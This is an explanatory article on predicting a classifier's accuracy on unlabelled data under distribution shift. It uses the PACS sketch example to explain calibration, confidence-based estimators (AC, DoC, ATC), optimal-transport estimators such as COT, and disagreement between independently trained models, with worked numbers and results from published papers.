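# Predicting a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data from the uncertainty of its representations

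## What does it mean to predict accuracy without labels?

A classifier assigns each input, such as an image, to one class from a fixed list. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly. Measuring accuracy requires a test set in which someone has labelled every input with its correct class. Predicting accuracy without labels means estimating it on inputs that nobody has labelled, typically because the classifier is being used on a new kind of data and labelling is slow or expensive.

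Suppose a neural network is trained on photographs to recognise dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people. It correctly classifies 95% of the photographs kept back from training. Its owner now wants to run it on a few thousand sketches of the same seven things. The network will give each sketch a class and a probability, but this output does not show how many of the classes are wrong. The owner would want to know the accuracy before using the results, which are probably usable at 90% but close to useless at 50%.

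The example follows a real dataset, PACS, which Li, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017). They built it because earlier benchmarks for this kind of transfer contained only photographs and had become too easy. PACS holds 9,991 images of the seven classes above in four styles, called domains. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) gives the split as 1,670 photos, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. To measure how much the domains differ, Li and colleagues compared accuracy after training within a domain with accuracy after training only on the other domains. The average drop was 20.2%, against 10.0% for VLCS, a benchmark made of photographs. When they fine-tuned AlexNet, an early image network, on three domains and tested it on the fourth, it scored 87.70% on photos, about 63% on paintings and on cartoons, and 54.07% on sketches.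 These figures are long out of date as a measure of what networks can do, but they show that one training recipe can lead to very different accuracies, depending on the test domain.

### The task written out

Call the distribution of data that the classifier learned from the source, and the distribution it meets in use the target. An accuracy estimator takes a trained classifier $f$, some labelled source data that $f$ did not train on, and $n$ unlabelled target inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. It returns a number $\hat a_T$, which should lie close to the true target accuracy

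$$a_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $y_i$ is the correct class of $x_i$ and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The $y_i$ exist, but nobody has recorded them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, start from the same three ingredients and add that the aim is not to improve $f$ on the target. The classifier stays as it is.

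Deng and Zheng, in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, call the problem Automatic model Evaluation, or AutoEval, and require source and target to share the same classes. A sketch of a violin would break this requirement, because none of the seven classes is correct for it. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, separate the case of one model and many unlabelled test sets from the case of many models and one test set, where the aim is to rank the models. The owner of the archive has one model, so there is nothing to rank.

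Some papers instead predict the generalisation gap, which in this setting is the accuracy on held-out source data minus the accuracy on target data, $g = a_S - a_T$. This is the same task, because the owner can estimate $a_S$ from labelled photographs. If $a_S$ is 95%, a predicted gap of 30 points is a predicted accuracy of 95 − 30 = 65%. An error of five points in the gap is an error of five points in the accuracy, with the sign reversed. With 1,000 held-out photographs and 95% accuracy, the standard error of $a_S$ is about 0.7 points. This rarely matters much compared with the error in predicting target accuracy, which in Garg and colleagues' main comparison averaged from under one point to more than forty, depending on the estimator and the shift.

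### What can change between source and target

Any difference between the two distributions counts as distribution shift. The usual classification starts from the two ways of factoring the joint probability of inputs and labels,

$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y),$$

and asks which factor moved.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, while the distribution of labels given the input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs may be tested on sketches, where a drawing of a giraffe is still labelled "giraffe". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a similar example, with photos of cats and dogs in training and cartoons of them at test time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

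Label shift is a change in how common the classes are, $P(y)$, while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, during an influenza epidemic, a program that infers diagnoses from symptoms is used on many more patients with influenza, but their symptoms are the same as last year. According to the textbook's chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, the label shift assumption suits this case because diseases cause symptoms.

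Concept shift changes $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, while the input distribution $P(x)$ stays the same. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), it can arise where the classes depend on a frame of reference. For example, a car may count as "expensive" in one decade but not the next, even at the same price. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls this perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, since $P(y \mid x)$ is what a supervised model tries to learn. Because $P(x)$ is unchanged, accuracy can fall without any change in the distribution of the unlabelled inputs, so no estimator can work without some assumption about the shift.

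Real shifts may not fit neatly into these categories. A new archive may differ from the photographs in both style and its proportion of horses. Even a change in style alone fits the textbook definition of covariate shift only loosely. Garg and colleagues show that accuracy can be recovered under a version of covariate shift that also requires every target input to be of a kind that occurs in the source, and very few photographs look like line drawings.

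### Neighbouring problems

Estimating accuracy is a different problem from judging whether a single prediction is correct. An accuracy estimator only has to get the total right, so mistakes on individual inputs can cancel. Suppose a network classifies 60 of 100 sketches correctly. A method that marks 60 sketches as "correct" estimates the accuracy perfectly, even if the network got 20 of those 60 wrong. It would also have missed 20 sketches that the network got right, so it would have misjudged 40 of the 100. Some estimators judge each input and add up the results, while others estimate the total directly.

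Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs unlike anything in the training data, often so that the system can decline to answer. A good detector trained only on photographs should flag nearly every sketch in the archive. These flags reveal little about accuracy, because a network can classify an unfamiliar picture correctly. The AlexNet of 2017 classified more than half of the sketches correctly, although its fine-tuning data contained none.

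The term "generalisation gap" causes a third confusion. In most of learning theory it means the difference between performance on the training data and performance on new data "drawn from the same distribution" (Jiang, 2019, *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Neural Networks*), so it involves no distribution shift. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) still uses the term this way, estimating the gap as test loss minus training loss.

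Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, showed how well one can predict that ordinary gap from the training data and the network's weights. Their raw material is the margin, the distance from a training example to the boundary at which the network would change its answer. The exact distance is intractable in a deep network, so they approximate it at a layer $l$ by

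$$d(x^l) = \frac{f_i(x^l) - f_j(x^l)}{\lVert \nabla_{x^l} f_i(x^l) - \nabla_{x^l} f_j(x^l) \rVert_2},$$

where $x^l$ is the example's representation at that layer (the vector of numbers by which the network encodes it), $f_i$ is the score of the true class and $f_j$ the score of its strongest rival. They divide the distances by the overall spread of the representations at the layer, since otherwise a mere rescaling of the weights would inflate them. Five statistics then summarise the distribution of margins at each of four layers, which makes 20 numbers per network, and a linear regression on the logarithms of these numbers predicts the gap. They fitted it separately to 216 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small images in ten classes), 216 residual networks on the same data and 324 residual networks on its 100-class sibling CIFAR-100. The adjusted $R^2$, roughly the share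 of the variation in the gap that the regression accounts for, came to 0.94, 0.87 and 0.97.

Those are strong fits, but they do not help the owner of the archive. All 20 numbers come from the training data and the weights, so the method yields one prediction per model, whatever the test set. Swap the photographs for sketches and the predicted gap does not move. The two gaps in fact sit end to end:

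$$a_{\text{train}} - a_T = (a_{\text{train}} - a_S) + (a_S - a_T).$$

The margin method predicts the first bracket, which the owner can already measure. An accuracy estimator is after the second.

Later work has also cast doubt on the wider family of such measures. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 network on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and tracked the path norm, a well-regarded measure that depends on the weights. With a small training set, changing only the optimisation algorithm reduced the path norm from around $10^5$ to around $10^{-1}$, while the test error barely changed. The path norm is a different quantity from the margin statistics, so this does not refute the regressions, but it does make a close fit on one pool of networks weak evidence that a regression will work on networks trained slightly differently.

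### Two ways to score an estimator

To test an estimator, researchers take target datasets that do have labels, hide the labels from the estimator, and compare its output with the truth. With $K$ target datasets the mean absolute error is

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lvert \hat a_k - a_k \rvert,$$

in percentage points. Garg and colleagues report this figure. Other papers report a correlation between the estimator's score and the true accuracy across datasets; Deng and colleagues, for instance, use $R^2$. One reason is practical. Many scores are not accuracies at all. A distance between two datasets has no natural percentage scale, so it has no MAE until somebody fits a line that converts distance into accuracy, and fitting the line takes datasets with labels.

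A high correlation can coexist with a large error because correlation ignores scale and offset. If the true accuracies on three target sets are 90, 70 and 50% and an estimator returns 95, 85 and 75%, the correlation is 1, but the MAE is 15 points and the largest error is on the set where the classifier does worst. An estimator can also have a small error without distinguishing between the sets. If the true accuracies are 84, 85 and 86%, an estimator that returns 85% for every set has an MAE of 0.7 points.

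Deng and Zheng, for example, made thousands of synthetic test sets by rotating, recolouring and otherwise altering labelled images. Across these sets, accuracy had a rank correlation of about −0.91 with a measure of each set's distance from the training data. They then used a line fitted to the synthetic sets to predict accuracy on real ones. The prediction for SVHN, a set of house-number digits, was 26.28%, close to the true 25.46%. The predictions were too low for USPS, another set of digits (50.14% against a true 64.08%), and for the Caltech photographs (79.77% against 93.40%). Scale is not the only cause of these errors, since a line fitted to synthetic sets need not suit real ones.

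An experiment by Garg and colleagues gives some idea of how much a better line can reduce the error. They tested a confidence-based estimator on shifts that introduce unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and its MAE was 24.41 points. After they refitted its output with a straight line, using labelled target sets that contained only the familiar subtypes, the MAE fell to 13.26. The refit removed slightly less than half of the error, and it needed the kind of labels that the owner of an archive lacks.

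The right evaluation metric depends on how the predictions will be used. Choosing which of ten archives to label first requires only the right order, but deciding whether to trust the classifier on one archive requires the accuracy itself, so a correlation without an MAE is of little help there. The number of datasets also matters. With photographs as the source, PACS leaves three targets, and almost any score can appear to track accuracy across three datasets. Larger collections exist, such as *ODP-Bench* (2025), which has 29 shifted test sets and 1,444 trained models. In its tests, ten estimation methods were effective on some shifts, such as synthetic corruptions, but not across the range of complex real ones.

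### Calibration

Most classifiers assign a probability to each class, and the largest of these is the classifier's confidence in its answer. Under the definition used in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a classifier is perfectly calibrated if a share $p$ of all predictions made with confidence $p$ is correct. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

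The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and average the differences with weights proportional to the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\lvert B_m \rvert}{n}\,\bigl\lvert \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr\rvert.$$

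Suppose 100 held-out photographs fall into two bins. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.90, and the network gets 51 of them right, an accuracy of 0.85. The other forty have an average confidence of 0.60, and the network gets 28 right, an accuracy of 0.70. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Over all 100 photographs, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.79. The two nearly agree, even though neither bin is well calibrated, because the overconfidence in one bin offsets the underconfidence in the other. In general, the average confidence differs from the accuracy by at most the ECE.

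Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were overconfident, while a small network of an older design was not. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later reported that some newer families of network are highly accurate and well calibrated. An accuracy estimator can also be calibrated, which means that its predicted accuracies match the true ones across datasets. For example, when it predicts 70% accuracy for a group of target sets, the true accuracy on them is near 70%.

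Calibration is relative to a distribution, and the owner can check it only on the photographs. If the network classifies 100 sketches with the same confidences as before, sixty around 0.90 and forty around 0.60, but gets only 36 of the sixty and 12 of the forty right, its accuracy is now 48% and its ECE has risen from 0.07 to 0.30. The average confidence is still 0.78, and it is the only one of the three figures the owner can compute without labels.

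## How do estimators based on the classifier's confidence work?

Networks usually become less confident on inputs unlike their training data. The simplest accuracy estimators convert that drop in confidence into a predicted accuracy. They need only the class probabilities the network already produces, so they don't require training a second model or changing the original one.

The network assigns probability $p_j(x)$ to class $j$ on input $x$, and its confidence is $s(x) = \max_j p_j(x)$. The average confidence is $\bar s_S$ on the held-out source data and $\bar s_T$ on the target data.

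### Average confidence and difference of confidences

Average confidence, or AC, takes the mean confidence on the target data as the predicted accuracy:

$$\hat a_{\text{AC}} = \bar s_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j p_j(x_i).$$

On data where the network is perfectly calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy.

Suppose the owner has ten held-out photographs, on which the network's confidences are .99, .97, .95, .93, .90, .88, .82, .75, .60 and .55. It classifies eight correctly. On ten sketches, its confidences are .96, .92, .88, .80, .74, .68, .62, .58, .52 and .45. These average .715, so AC predicts 71.5% accuracy on the sketches.

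The photographs already give a reason to doubt this figure. Their average confidence is .834, but the accuracy on them is .80, so the network is overconfident by 3.4 points. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed the difference of confidences, or DoC, which starts from the known source accuracy and subtracts the fall in confidence:

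$$\hat a_{\text{DoC}} = a_S - (\bar s_S - \bar s_T).$$

In the example, the DoC estimate is 80 − (83.4 − 71.5) = 68.1%. The formula can also be written as $\bar s_T - (\bar s_S - a_S)$, which is AC minus the overconfidence measured on the source. AC assumes that the network's average confidence on the target equals its accuracy there, while DoC assumes that the two differ by the same amount on the target as on the source.

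DoC therefore adds little once the network's average confidence matches its accuracy on the source. Temperature scaling is a common way to make the two match. It divides the scores behind the probabilities by one constant, chosen on held-out source data, which changes the confidences but never the predicted class. Garg and colleagues measured AC and DoC before and after temperature scaling on natural variants of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Scaling reduced the MAE of AC from 18.13 to 6.02 points and that of DoC from 8.13 to 5.76, removing nearly all of DoC's advantage.

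### Counting inputs above a threshold

Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, is the method that Garg and colleagues proposed in the same paper. It replaces the average with a count. On the source data, it picks a threshold $t$ such that the share of inputs below $t$ equals the error rate:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in \text{source}} \mathbf{1}[s(x) < t] = 1 - a_S,$$

where $m$ is the number of held-out source inputs. The predicted accuracy is then the share of target inputs at or above the same threshold:

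$$\hat a_{\text{ATC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s(x_i) \ge t].$$

The network got two of the ten photographs wrong, so two of their confidences should lie below the threshold. A threshold of .70 works, since only .60 and .55 fall below it. Five of the ten sketches have a confidence above .70, so ATC predicts 50% accuracy on the sketches.

Any threshold above .60 and up to .75 fits the photographs equally well. Seven sketches pass at the low end of that range, which gives a predicted accuracy of 70%, but only four pass at .75, which gives 40%. This ambiguity is likely with a small labelled set, but it nearly disappears with thousands of held-out photographs because their confidences lie much closer together.

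The three predictions differ by more than 21 points because they respond to different changes in the confidences. The sketches' average confidence is 11.9 points below the photographs', so DoC subtracts 11.9 points from 80%. ATC subtracts 30 points because the share of inputs above .70 has fallen from eight in ten to five in ten. A sketch with confidence .68 adds .68 to the sum in AC but nothing to the count in ATC. ATC can also give the highest prediction of the three. If eight sketches had a confidence of .76 and the other two .60 and .55, AC would give 72.3% and DoC 68.9%, both close to their earlier values, but ATC would give 80% because eight in ten inputs would still be above .70.

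We can't tell from these confidences which estimate is closest without the missing labels. ATC assumes that the share of target inputs below the source threshold matches the target error rate. The inputs below the threshold don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong, and the confidences don't have to be accurate probabilities. If the same rescaling moved all source and target confidences closer to 1 while keeping their order, this would change AC but not ATC.

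Garg and colleagues tried two scores in ATC, the confidence and the negative entropy, $\sum_j p_j(x)\log p_j(x)$. The negative entropy is highest when the network puts all its probability on one class. Unlike the confidence, it depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

They also proved that ATC is correct in a simplified case. A linear classifier separates two classes using one informative feature and one misleading feature, which agrees with the label most of the time in the source data. Errors occur only where the misleading feature disagrees with the label. If it disagrees more often in the target data, the number of errors and the number of inputs below the threshold grow in the same proportion, so the old threshold stays correct. This guarantee no longer holds when the informative feature itself changes. If its largest values disappear from the target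 data, ATC can overestimate the accuracy.

### The original experiments

Guillory and colleagues tested their method on 12 networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to large residual networks. Their six natural test sets included a re-collected version of ImageNet, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. Assuming that accuracy stayed the same as on the source data would have given an average error of 23 percentage points. The average error was 9.2 points for AC and 7.2 for DoC in the form given above.

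The 46% cut in error reported for DoC on natural shifts comes from a version that fits a straight line from the difference in confidence to the drop in accuracy. The line is fitted on images with artificial corruptions and then applied to natural shifts. This version had an MAE of 5.0 points, against 9.2 for AC, while the plain formula cuts AC's error by only about a fifth. The fitted version is still a realistic option, because a blurred copy of a labelled photograph keeps its label and the owner can make as many copies as needed. But the line has to suit both the shift and the network. The gain shrank for networks whose training had already included similar corruptions, and it vanished for one of them. DoC still beat every distance between feature distributions tested on the natural shifts, and most of those distances did worse than AC.

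Garg and colleagues evaluated ATC on more kinds of data: corrupted and re-collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, handwritten digits, satellite images, cell images, product reviews and online comments. They trained DenseNet121 and ResNet50 networks on most of the image data and DistilBERT, a small language model, on the text. With temperature scaling, the MAE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 11.91 points for AC, 11.08 for DoC and 3.87 for ATC with negative entropy. On the natural variants of ImageNet, the figures were 6.02, 5.76 and 0.80. The gap was much smaller on the cell images, at 4.84 points for AC and 4.47 for ATC.

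Without temperature scaling, ATC's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 was 4.21 points, far below the errors of AC and DoC with scaling. This fits the idea that a threshold depends less on whether the confidences are accurate probabilities. Scaling did not always help ATC. On corrupted ImageNet, it raised the error of the entropy version from 2.61 to 4.89 points but lowered that of the maximum-confidence version from 3.34 to 2.53. The classifier's owner would not know in advance which score to use.

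The estimators' errors were larger when the test data contained new subtypes of familiar classes. The BREEDS benchmark builds such shifts from ImageNet, so a network might learn "dog" from golden retrievers and then be tested on huskies. Across its four datasets, the errors of AC and DoC were between 21 and 30 points, and those of ATC with negative entropy were between about 7 and 18. Even after Garg and colleagues refitted DoC with labelled data, in the experiment described earlier, its error was above the 10.22 points of ATC, which had no fitted line. ATC is clearly the better estimator on these data, but an average error of 18 points on one of the four datasets could still lead an owner to trust an unreliable classifier.

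### Confident and wrong

AC, DoC and ATC with maximum confidence reduce each target input to a single number. If confidence has the same distribution on the sketches as on the photographs, DoC and ATC predict the source accuracy, however many sketches the network gets wrong. For the hundred sketches at the end of the previous section, the true accuracy is 48%, but AC predicts 78%, and DoC and ATC both predict 79%, the accuracy on the photographs.

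A network can easily end up in this state because its probabilities compare the known classes with one another and must add up to one, so they do not measure how closely an input resembles the training data. A sketched horse with a long neck may look much more like a giraffe than any of the other six classes. The network then gives "giraffe" a high probability, and this confident error raises all three accuracy estimates. Temperature scaling on the photographs cannot correct this, because it uses no sketches. Replacing confidence with negative entropy does not help either, because negative entropy is also high when the network gives the wrong class a high probability.

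The largest errors in these papers follow this pattern. Guillory and colleagues included ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong. Averaged over the 12 networks, accuracy was 87 points lower there than on ordinary ImageNet. AC had an error of 47.6 points, and plain DoC did about as badly. Fitting the line on corrupted images reduced the error to 38.9 points, and fitting it on natural shifts reduced it to 29.3, which is still too large to be useful. ImageNet-A is an extreme test, but ordinary changes of subtype can cause similarly large errors. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) reports shifts on one of the BREEDS datasets where ATC predicted an error rate of around 10% and the true rate was close to 100%.

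### Using the class frequencies as well

Some confident errors do change how often each class is predicted, which can be measured without labels. If the network mistakes many horses for giraffes, it will predict "giraffe" too often and "horse" too rarely. Lu and colleagues call the difference between the predicted and true class frequencies pseudo-label shift, where a pseudo-label is the class the network predicts. On corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, AC's error grew strongly with this shift. The true class frequencies in the target data are unknown, so Lu and colleagues assume they are close to those in the source data.

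Their estimator, confidence optimal transport or COT, measures how far the network's outputs are from labels with those frequencies. Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here one distribution consists of the probability vectors for the target inputs. The other consists of source labels, written as vectors with a 1 for the class and 0 elsewhere. The cost of moving a probability vector $x$ to a label vector $y$ is

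$$c(x, y) = \lVert x - y \rVert_\infty,$$

the largest absolute difference between any two matching entries. (In this formula $x$ is the network's output, not the image.) COT's predicted error rate is the lowest average cost:

$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{COT}} = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, \lVert p(x_i) - y_j \rVert_\infty, \qquad \hat a_{\text{COT}} = 1 - \hat\epsilon_{\text{COT}},$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of the total that moves from output $i$ to label $j$. Every output must receive a label, and every class must be used as often as it occurs in the source. Because the entries of a probability vector add up to one, the cost simplifies to one minus the probability that the network gave to the assigned class. An output of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) costs 0.2 if it goes to the first class and 0.9 if it goes to the second.

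In a small example, a network classifies four sketches as horses or dogs, and the two classes are equally common among the photographs. The network gives "horse" probabilities of .9, .8, .7 and .6, so it calls all four sketches horses. AC averages these probabilities and predicts an accuracy of 75%. COT must assign two sketches to each class, and it chooses the assignment with the highest average probability. It keeps the first two as horses, with probabilities of .9 and .8, and makes the last two dogs, with probabilities of .3 and .4. The average is .6, so COT predicts an accuracy of 60%. This is closer than AC's prediction if two of the sketches really are dogs, because the true accuracy is then 50%, but further off if all four are horses and the true accuracy is 100%.

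AC's predicted error is the average transport cost of sending every input to the class the network predicts, which is $1 - s(x)$ for each input. COT also requires the class frequencies to match the source. This requirement cannot lower the cost, so COT never predicts a lower error than AC, and the two agree when the predicted frequencies already match. Lu and colleagues also prove that, if the true class frequencies have not changed, COT's predicted error is at least half the pseudo-label shift. AC has no such lower bound and can predict almost no error even when the network puts nearly every input in one class.

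*Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method, whose cost was half the sum of the absolute differences between a probability vector and a label. This also equals one minus the probability of the assigned class, so the two versions give the same estimate. The earlier experiments covered three networks and corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. COT's average MAE on the three datasets was between 1.8 and 2.9 points, compared with 4.5 to 5.1 for ATC and 9.2 to 13.0 for AC. COT needs more data than ATC because it has to compare whole distributions. It worked best with an average of at least ten target inputs per class and got worse with only one or two, so an archive of a few thousand sketches in seven classes is easily large enough.

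The later paper adds a thresholded variant, COTT. It computes the same assignment but counts the inputs whose cost reaches a threshold, chosen on source data so that the count matches the known error rate. This prevents a few very large costs from dominating the result. Lu and colleagues compared the estimators on residual networks for images and DistilBERT for text, all after temperature scaling. The table gives some of their mean absolute errors in percentage points, with negative entropy as the score for ATC.

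| Data and shift | AC | DoC | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 9.10 | 8.53 | 3.37 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 10.83 | 8.76 | 6.63 | 2.09 | 2.59 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 10.34 | 9.28 | 3.41 | 3.24 | 1.42 |
| ImageNet, natural variants | 8.50 | 7.43 | 2.60 | 3.88 | 2.41 |
| Entity-30 (BREEDS), new subtypes | 27.57 | 26.81 | 8.57 | 15.11 | 5.94 |
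| Nonliving-26 (BREEDS), new subtypes | 31.37 | 30.54 | 16.56 | 17.80 | 10.46 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.62 | 2.35 | 1.54 | 2.43 | 2.01 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.54 | 0.96 | 2.30 | 1.23 | 4.68 |

COT had a lower error than AC on every dataset tested, but it did not consistently beat ATC. It did worse than ATC on new subtypes, where most of the improvement came from combining transport with a threshold (COTT). The results for new subtypes also need some care, because two other BREEDS datasets, Entity-13 and Living-17, have the same printed errors to two decimals for every method except COTT, probably because of a copying mistake.

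Estimates can be wrong when the assumption about class frequencies fails. Lu and colleagues attribute COTT's error of 4.68 points on the comments dataset to label shift, which made it overestimate the error rate. The owner of the sketches faces the same risk if the archive belonged to a horse breeder, because a large share of the predicted horses would be correct and COT would count some of them as errors.

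### A radar detector at sea

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to radar detection in surroundings that change by the hour. The classifier is a residual network that decides whether each cell of a radar echo contains a target or only clutter, the unwanted reflections from the sea. The paper's estimator, probabilistic optimal transport (POT), has the same formula and cost as COT and uses the label frequencies from the training stage as its reference.

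The data came from a coastal radar at Yantai in China, which recorded 71 groups of echoes over three days in November 2022. The sea ranged from fairly calm to rough. The targets were two steel buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated object added to the recordings. Eight detectors were each trained on one group and tested on the other 70, which makes 560 estimates. Most groups might have low error rates, so an ordinary MAE could hide failures on the hard ones. The groups were therefore sorted into bands by true error rate, and the MAEs of the bands were averaged with equal weight.

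With two classes, target and clutter, this balanced error was 32.17 points for AC, 31.45 for DoC, 27.09 for ATC and 3.76 for POT. With five classes, four targets and clutter, it was 38.28 for AC, 35.11 for DoC, 31.41 for the better version of ATC and 9.51 for POT. A thresholded version of POT lowered the error to 2.17 with two classes and 6.20 with five. These gaps are much wider than those on most of the image data. The balanced measure gives extra weight to severe failures, where AC is at its worst, but an operator deciding whether to retrain the detector needs the lower error that POT has in those cases.

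Zang and colleagues found that AC's error rose as the predicted class frequencies drifted while the true ones did not. POT's error showed no similar rise and mostly stayed below 10 points. When the drift was small, both methods gave similar and fairly accurate estimates.

An example helps explain why POT can do so well with two classes. Suppose 30 of 100 cells contain a target, and the detector confidently finds 15, confidently misses the other 15 and makes no other mistakes. The true error rate is 15%. AC predicts almost no error because the confidences are all near 1. POT has to assign 30 cells to "target" to match the training frequencies, and 15 of these have a target probability near zero. Each of those 15 adds nearly 1 to POT's error total, so it predicts an error rate close to 15%. The prediction is accurate here because every error goes in the same direction, which makes the drift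 in class frequencies equal to the error rate.

Now suppose the detector also mistakes 15 cells of clutter for targets. The true error rate rises to 30%, but the number of predicted targets is back at 30. POT can accept every prediction at almost no transport cost, so, like AC, it estimates that the detector is nearly perfect. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be impossible to identify from the output and label distributions alone if they leave the overall class proportions unchanged.

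## What does disagreement between models reveal about accuracy?

When two models give different answers for the same input, at least one is wrong, because each input has only one correct class. Counting these disagreements requires no labels, and it can reveal errors that class frequencies don't. For example, if a radar detector's misses and false alarms balance, they don't show up in the class frequencies, but a second detector might give different answers on some of the same cells.

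### From disagreements to errors

Suppose models $h$ and $h'$ classify the same $n$ target inputs. Their disagreement rate is

$$d_T(h, h') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h'(x_i)].$$

When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. If two networks disagree on 30 of 100 sketches, their average error rate is at least 15%. It could be much higher, because both networks may also be wrong on some of the sketches where they agree.

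Let $u$ be the share of inputs that exactly one model gets right, $v$ the share on which the models give two different wrong answers, and $w$ the share on which they give the same wrong answer. Then

$$d_T = u + v, \qquad \text{average error} = \tfrac{u}{2} + v + w.$$

The disagreement rate equals the models' average error rate when $u = 2w$, that is, when both models make the same mistake on one input for every two that only one model gets right. We can measure $u + v$ on unlabelled data, but not $w$, so estimating the error rate from disagreement requires an assumption about how often the models make the same mistake.

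Suppose two networks each misclassify 20 of 100 sketches. If they give the same wrong answer on 10 sketches and each gets 10 others wrong on its own, they disagree on 20, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate. But if both mistake the same 18 horses for giraffes and each makes only two other mistakes, they disagree on just four sketches. Using the disagreement rate to estimate error would then give an accuracy of 96%, when the true figure is 80%. Two networks with an error rate of 4% could also disagree on four sketches.

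### Two runs of the same training

Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that two networks trained on separate samples of the same data disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this nearly holds even when both networks learn from the same training set and differ only in their initial weights or in the order of the examples. They call it the generalisation disagreement equality, or GDE:

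$$\mathbb{E}_{h,h'}[d(h,h')] = \mathbb{E}_{h}[e(h)],$$

where $e(h)$ is the error rate of $h$ and the averages run over the random choices made in training. In one experiment they trained small residual networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on new images from the same distribution. Networks with different initial weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images. When the training data differed as well, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%.

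On many inputs the runs disagree more often than they are wrong, and on many others less often, but the differences nearly cancel overall. So the equality can't be explained by every run classifying easy inputs correctly and guessing at random on hard ones, since error and disagreement would then match on each input.

Jiang and colleagues proved that two runs disagree, on average, exactly as often as a single run is wrong if the ensemble of runs is calibrated. The ensemble's probability for a class is the share of runs that predict it. For example, if the ensemble is calibrated, then among all the sketches that 80% of runs classify as horses and 20% as dogs, 80% are horses and 20% are dogs. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on one of these sketches with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A single run is wrong on a horse with probability 0.2 and on a dog with probability 0.8, so its error rate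 is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. For any other share $q$, both figures are $2q(1-q)$. Adding up the groups gives the equality for the whole dataset, and the full proof also covers more than two classes.

A second run can take the place of the labels because, within each group, the runs' predictions have the same distribution as the labels. If only half of the sketches in the example were horses, a run's error rate would rise to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50, but the disagreement rate would stay at 0.32.

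The theorem also applies under distribution shift, provided that the ensemble is calibrated on the target data. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, checking this would take target labels, which the method is meant to do without. They also prove that the gap between disagreement and error is no larger than a measure of the ensemble's calibration error, but this bound is loose. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with different initial weights, the bound was 9.8 points and the actual gap was 3.0. The theorem concerns averages over many runs, and it is still unclear why the disagreement between a single pair of models is usually so close to their error.

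They tested the equality under shift on PACS, using pairs of ResNet50 networks trained on one domain and evaluated on all four. With networks pre-trained on ImageNet, it held approximately for all but three of the twelve shifts: photos to cartoons, photos to sketches and sketches to photos. The owner of the sketch archive faces one of these three. Pre-training often improved the match, which is surprising because one would expect networks with the same starting features to share more mistakes.

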